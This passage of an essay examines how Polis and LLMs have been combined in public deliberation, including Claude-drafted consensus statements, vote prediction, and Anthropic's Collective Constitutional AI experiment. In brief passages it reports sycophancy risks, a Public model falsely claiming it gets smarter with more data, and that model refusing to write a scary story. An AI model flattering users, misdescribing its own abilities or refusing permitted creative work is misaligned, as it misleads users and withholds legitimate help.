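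Claude produced six statements. One held that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community" and that compromise can go a long way. Another recommended better urban planning and transport. Small and colleagues thought the six captured the tone and style of real consensus statements. The conversation had ended in 2018, so they could not put the statements to its participants.

Connor compared Claude's six statements with the ten statements from residents that had the highest ratios of agreement to disagreement. Residents wanted the city to consider traffic before approving new developments (656 to 20) and wanted officials with a stake in a project to abstain from voting on it (509 to 23). They also complained about developers and cable companies, sometimes by name. Claude's statements mentioned none of these conflicts. In most of them, an unspecified "we" was supposed to improve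 things, whereas residents wanted local government to do it.

Six statements from one prompt can't show how Claude usually writes, as Connor acknowledges. The method also explains much of the vagueness, because Claude worked from a summary that had already lost the street names and complaints, and the instruction encouraged safe statements. Vagueness is still a problem for Polis, because vague statements score well. A vague statement with 95% agreement in each of two groups has a group-aware consensus score of 0.90, while a concrete proposal with 85% agreement in each scores 0.72. If a model adds a few dozen vague statements to a conversation, they could fill the top of the ranking.

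A vote is a weak check on a summary's accuracy. Nearly everyone in any town would agree that people want a safe community, even if the model had misidentified what people in Bowling Green were arguing about. It would be more useful to show members of each group a summary of that group's position and ask what is wrong or missing.

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" comes closer to this. Participants write their opinions, an AI drafts statements for the group, participants criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is much better evidence than the 2023 pilot could offer, because the study used live participants and compared the AI with human mediators. It supports the proposal that AI can draft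 a group's common position, at least when the group can correct the draft. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites the system as a sign that LLMs can make discussion more inclusive, but warns of made-up content, bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy would be hard to notice here, because a statement that flatters everyone also gets the most approval.

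Jigsaw has since put AI-written statements to a vote on a national scale. For the 250th anniversary of the United States, it worked with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, to turn people's answers about freedom and equality into a "declaration" of 27 ideals. Ground News' *AI polling* reports that more than 2,400 people took part and that most of the statements had over 80% agreement. According to Power 107's *AI polling*, one statement was that the law should treat everybody alike. Few people would probably vote against that, but two parties would probably draft different bills from it. The organisers also singled out one ideal that no congressional district opposed, though 2,400 participants spread over 435 districts would average only five or six people in each.

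### Predicting votes

In the 2018 conversation, the average participant did not vote on 82% of the statements. Polis fills those gaps with averages, but a good estimate of how each person would have voted would be better. Small and colleagues tested whether a language model trained only to continue text, with no further training as an assistant, could supply such estimates. They reported that its predictions were nearly perfectly calibrated.

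Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If the model gives an 80% chance of agreement in 100 cases and 80 of them turn out to be agreements, it is calibrated at that level. If the same holds at 30%, 60% and so on, it is calibrated throughout.

A model can pass this test even if its predictions don't distinguish between individuals. Suppose that two opinion groups have 50 members each, and that 45 people in the first group and 5 in the second agree with a statement. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of agreeing is perfectly calibrated, since 50 of the 100 do agree, but it misses the disagreement between the groups. Without the correction for small numbers, the true consensus score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the score calculated from the predictions is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

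If two groups are the same size and the overall average is correct, underestimating the difference between them always raises the score. So a well-calibrated model could still make a town look more united than it is. The model in the experiment may have done much better than the one in this example, but the calibration result doesn't show whether it did. To find out, someone would have to hide some real votes, have the model predict them, and count the errors separately for each group, including the smallest. A conversation with more disagreement than Bowling Green's would be a harder and more informative test.

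Small and colleagues argued that such predictions may be used to amplify participants but never to replace them. They distanced themselves from Ion, a Romanian government chatbot from 2023 that was supposed to report citizens' wishes in real time. Under their rule, organizers could predict which statements might have support in both groups and show those to more people, whose actual votes would then decide. Filling the gaps in a final result with predictions and presenting it as what the public thinks would break the rule.

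The rule also makes practical sense because a prediction is based on the opinions someone already has, and discussion can change those opinions, as it did at vTaiwan's 2024 workshop. A model's predictions from the earlier votes could not have accounted for what people later heard from each other.

### Claude as a participant

In a separate experiment, Claude itself voted on the Bowling Green statements. Its votes were closer to those of the more progressive of the two opinion groups (p = 0.000186). If Claude leaned towards neither group, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 5,400 times. The p-value does not measure how far Claude leaned, and the result applies to one 2023 model and one American town.

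This leaning is a reason to be careful with all the other uses. A model that leans toward one group's views may describe them more sympathetically or predict that group's votes better. Readers might not notice, because a summary could give one side the better arguments even if every sentence in it were accurate.

Later research on simulated people found related problems. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues found that models told to argue from particular political positions tended to drift towards their own biases. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, found that models asked to answer as members of a demographic group often gave an outsider's picture of it and understated how much its members differ. Their criticism applies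 less directly to vote prediction in Polis, which can use a person's own earlier votes instead of a demographic label. But calibration can hide this flattening, and the warning against replacing participants looks stronger now than it did in 2023. Researchers have meanwhile gone on to simulate whole discussions, the subject of *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026).

A political leaning would also matter in moderation, where an LLM could affect which statements people see. Small and colleagues wanted moderators to remove only abuse. A statement that looks irrelevant to a moderator may be important to the person who wrote it. Moderators are commonly stricter than this. Connor counted 896 statements in the public data from 2018, while the newspaper counted 609 in the conversation. If moderators removed the rest, they removed about a third.

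There was some reason to remove statements. Wright warns that unmoderated conversations put people off with a huge number of statements, many of them nonsensical, off topic or nearly identical. If the same number of votes had been spread over 896 statements, each would have received about 250 on average instead of 370. An LLM could reduce the problem by finding near-duplicates and showing each participant only one of them, which would save time without deleting anybody's opinion. Wright lists plans for later versions of Polis, including help for participants in writing statements and LLM recommendations to moderators. Whether the recommendations respect the 2023 position depends on what the model is told to look for. Flagging threats and spam would, but advising on which opinions are relevant would give a model with its own political leaning a say in the agenda.

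## Polis and the rules for an AI model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation founded by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, used a Polis conversation to write the principles for training an AI model. The results went directly into the training, whereas officials in Taiwan and Kentucky had been free to act on or ignore the results they received.

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, made this possible because it already starts from a written list of principles, the constitution. For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which is then used to train the model itself. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, and the company acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* its "outsized role" in selecting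 the model's values.

The team considered two similar platforms, All Our Ideas and Remesh, and built a prototype on the first. It chose Polis because both organisations had worked with its developers before, Anthropic on the 2023 experiments with Claude. Christopher Small is not an author of the resulting study, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), but Huang, Liao and colleagues thank him and others in it for "support and guidance". They selected the principles using the consensus score from the 2021 paper he co-wrote.

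### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race. Participants also needed to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is much less demanding than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it, so the sample represents Americans who were following AI.

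Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The published average of 34 votes per person looks like a mistake, since these totals give about 38 votes per person and 34 per submitted statement.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the conversation alone, using criteria set in advance. It kept 275 statements and removed about three quarters, compared with 44.8% in the open-ended conversations Gelauff studied. Many of those removed were duplicates or gibberish, and the moderators reworded some statements so that they could be kept. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This made technical sense, but it meant that people could influence how the model answered and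 not, for example, who was allowed to use it.

Huang and colleagues report that Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. Together they have 1,094 members, 92 more than the final sample. This is probably because the counts include invalid participants whom the team later removed, since Anthropic notes that its picture of the groups shows the raw data from before that step. The group sizes can't be used as shares of the final sample.

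The researchers next ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. The median score was 0.70. They took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because the training method was known to work with a document of that size. This produced an effective threshold of 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group. A statement with 80% agreement in both would have scored 0.64 and been excluded. Anthropic's document, rather than anything in the votes, therefore determined how much agreement a principle needed. The score also depends on how Polis draws the groups, so a different grouping could have changed which statements were included.

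Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* reports the votes on the two statements at the centre of the divide. One was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities (56% for, 25% against), and the other was that it should address historical injustices and systemic biases (58% for, 27% against). Neither made it into the rules, although both had a majority. The score protects any group that votes differently from the rest, and here it let opponents block principles meant to help minorities in society.

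Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging kept an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. It also discarded information about how often people raised an idea, and Anthropic was unsure whether this was the right trade-off. Participants never voted on the merged wording. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of constitutions, excluded the 75 finished principles because researchers had modified them, and used a selection of the participants' original statements instead.

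### How much of it came from the public?

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the 75 public principles beside the company's 58. About half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describe what the model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's warnings against giving medical or legal advice and several of its principles about non-Western audiences have no close match in the public list.

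The overlap is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, because the researchers started the conversation with 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference among 275 statements. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution, some almost word for word, and five of those nine were among the seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. One is the principle about "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", which Anthropic presents as an example of the public agreeing with its own constitution. Participants did vote for these statements and might have written something similar anyway, but the researchers could have tested the seeds' effect by recalculating the overlap without them.

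The two statements about marginalised communities and historical injustices were also seeds. The two other published examples of statements that failed for lack of consensus across groups were seeds too, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty. The researchers labelled all four as potentially controversial when they wrote them. Agreement and disagreement on the median statement were 75 percentage points apart, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". But the participants may have agreed simply because most statements asked for an AI that was honest, kind or helpful.

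### Two models with different constitutions

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller model at the time. One used the public constitution and the other, the "Standard" model, used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the training data, prompts and random seeds.

| Measure | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
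| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better response. The last row of the published paper's results table is labelled "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the worse of the two. But Huang and colleagues call the same numbers harmlessness scores in the text and in their description of the method, so the label is probably a mistake. They also write that people found the Standard model slightly more "helpful", where they must mean "harmless". On this reading, Anthropic's constitution did slightly better. Its 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant.

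The clearest result in favour of the public constitution concerns social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model in all nine categories. The reduction for disability was among the largest, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. A model trained to stick to facts may also be less likely to guess, which would reduce bias in every category. But the team trained only one model on each constitution, so it can't say how much the scores would vary if it repeated the training.

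On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the result isn't necessarily a failure, since people who ask for an impartial chatbot may not want one that shares their politics. Neither constitution removed the leaning found in the earlier experiment with Claude. Anthropic reports that both models' answers were slightly closer to liberals' than to conservatives'.

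None of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution, so the researchers relied on example responses to prompts that two of them had written to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why the landing was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. The Public model also refused to write a very scary story, in line with a principle to choose the response that is "least scary", but the Standard model wrote one.

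Other examples are less flattering. The public constitution includes a principle favoring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked if it could learn new things, the Public model said "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data. The Standard model correctly explained that its knowledge was fixed after training. Huang and colleagues rightly count the Public model's answer as consistent with the constitution, but it fits badly with the many public principles about honesty. They also asked the model whether it agreed with the principle of not giving information without high confidence, and report that it did. But in its full answer, the model also warned that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence "could limit transparency", which is an argument against the principle.

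One of the 75 principles favours the response most likely to go along with questions "without filter", while another rules out any advice that helps with unlawful acts. Such contradictions are hard to avoid when people vote on each principle separately. The researchers did not rank or weight the principles, and they acknowledge that trade-offs need much more human input.

Early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for their harmful earlier answers, until the team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data in training. The researchers also used the same prompts for both models, even though some public principles had little to do with those prompts. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake". The wording of the public principles may also have been a handicap, since more than half are positive. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that models trained with Constitutional AI followed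 negatively worded principles well but struggled with positive ones, though they did not test the Public model.

The experiment's results show that a public constitution can work about as well as the one written by Anthropic's researchers, with less bias and perhaps slightly more harmful answers. Audrey Tang made a much stronger claim in a talk transcribed by PDIS, Tang's office in the Taiwanese government. Tang said Anthropic had shown that the researchers' constitution "pales in comparison" with the public's.

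### Other alignment assemblies

The Anthropic project was one of five alignment assemblies on the 2023 roadmap in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, not all of which used Polis. For OpenAI, about 1,000 Americans ranked the risks of AI on All Our Ideas in June 2023. Democracy Technologies reports that they strongly supported regulation and ranked overregulation last among their worries. An assembly with Taiwan's digital ministry adapted the vTaiwan process to generative AI, and Tang mentioned a plan to use Polis for such assemblies in a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Of the other two, one asked participants in the Summit for Democracy about AI and democracy, and the other asked the Creative Commons community about AI training on openly licensed work. The roadmap names no platform for either. Taiwan also held an online assembly of 450 citizens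 on information integrity in March 2024, but ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*.

A separate project did use Polis, with a grant from OpenAI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how vTaiwan, the think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute consulted people in several countries in late 2023. An international group first discussed priorities for governing AI. Of its 389 statements, 307 had at least 70% agreement. A youth group then discussed the narrower question of whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on the local culture. Only 2 of its 51 statements reached 70% agreement.

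The groups contained different people, and neither was a representative sample, so the question may not explain the whole drop. The drop is still a reason to doubt that people in the Anthropic project would agree as much on more specific questions. Devine and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own results and Anthropic's. They also point out that their pilot had no decision-maker at the end of the process, as vTaiwan usually does.

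vTaiwan's later consultation on AI regulation, whose workshop showed how much people change their minds, came closer to a real decision. It used Polis to collect opinions and Mentimeter, a live polling tool, at the workshop. Yang and Bachmann describe it as input for Taiwan's proposed basic law on AI. But the Ministry of Digital Affairs dates the announcement of the draft law to 15 July 2024, five months before the consultation. By then the National Science and Technology Council had already consulted industry, government and academics, so vTaiwan's participants were commenting on a law that others had drafted.

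### Public input after 2023

Anthropic did not release the Public model, but the experiment had a small effect on its products. In March 2024 the company reported in its model card for Claude 3 that it had added to Claude's constitution a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from the Collective Constitutional AI research.

OpenAI has since gone further in adopting public input, though by a different method. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who mostly agreed with the Spec. The company made some changes where they disagreed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such feedback.

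OpenAI's survey gave the public more direct influence on released models than the 2023 experiment did, but less influence on the agenda. In Polis, participants can write a principle that nobody at the company had thought of. OpenAI's survey started from the company's own text, and the company decided which objections to accept. However, it is easier to check a company's response to a list of objections than to trace a vote through moderation, merging and training.

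### Bridging-based ranking and pluralistic alignment

Group-aware consensus is an early form of what is now known as bridging-based ranking, which favours content with support among people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts. Small and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that Community Notes built on Polis. The two have the same aim, but the calculation is quite different. In its basic form, Community Notes predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

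rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the user rates, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on an axis of opinion that the software works out from the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support. The term i_n is the remaining approval, which shared opinions can't explain, and a note needs a high i_n to appear under a post.

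If Community Notes borrowed from Polis, it took the idea rather than the formula. Unlike Polis, it doesn't sort people into groups, so its ranking doesn't depend on how the software divides them. It also uses only the ratings that people gave and doesn't fill in missing ones. But because it uses a single axis, it can miss a disagreement that runs along another.

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) used a third method, on Remesh. They scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, with groups defined by characteristics such as age, religion and political party. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 50% in another gets 0.50, and one with 70% in both gets 0.70. Group-aware consensus gives them nearly equal scores, 0.475 and 0.49. This score is also easier to interpret, because 70% support in every group gives 0.70 however many groups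 there are. But one small group with few votes can decide the result.

Konya and colleagues criticise constitutions like the public one for vagueness. Their example, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", is the fourth of the 75 principles. It leaves the definition of good qualities to a grader model, so the public hasn't really decided anything. They propose that the public choose the goals and experts write precise rules for reaching them. They tried this on conversations about mental health, with about 600 members of the public and seven experts. Support for the resulting sets of goals was 96 to 98% overall and at least 92% in every group. An earlier process that asked people about a policy on the same subject had reached 76%.

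They suspect that people share goals but disagree about what will achieve them. If so, it makes sense to leave the rules to experts. But goals may instead attract more support because they are less specific, and the real disagreements may reappear when the experts write the rules. Asking the public to vote on the finished rules as well would help show which explanation is right.

Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims at AI that serves people with differing values, can borrow two practices from Polis, letting participants write the options and testing for support across groups. Both help to find principles that nearly everyone accepts, but a model also has to answer questions on which people remain divided. Polis identifies the statements that set each group apart, and a model could use them to present each side's position fairly. The Anthropic project left these statements out of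 its constitution, and Konya and colleagues leave conflicting values to future work. People also disagree about how to handle such conflicts. When Devine and colleagues asked young people whether AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions in their answers, 144 agreed and 106 disagreed.
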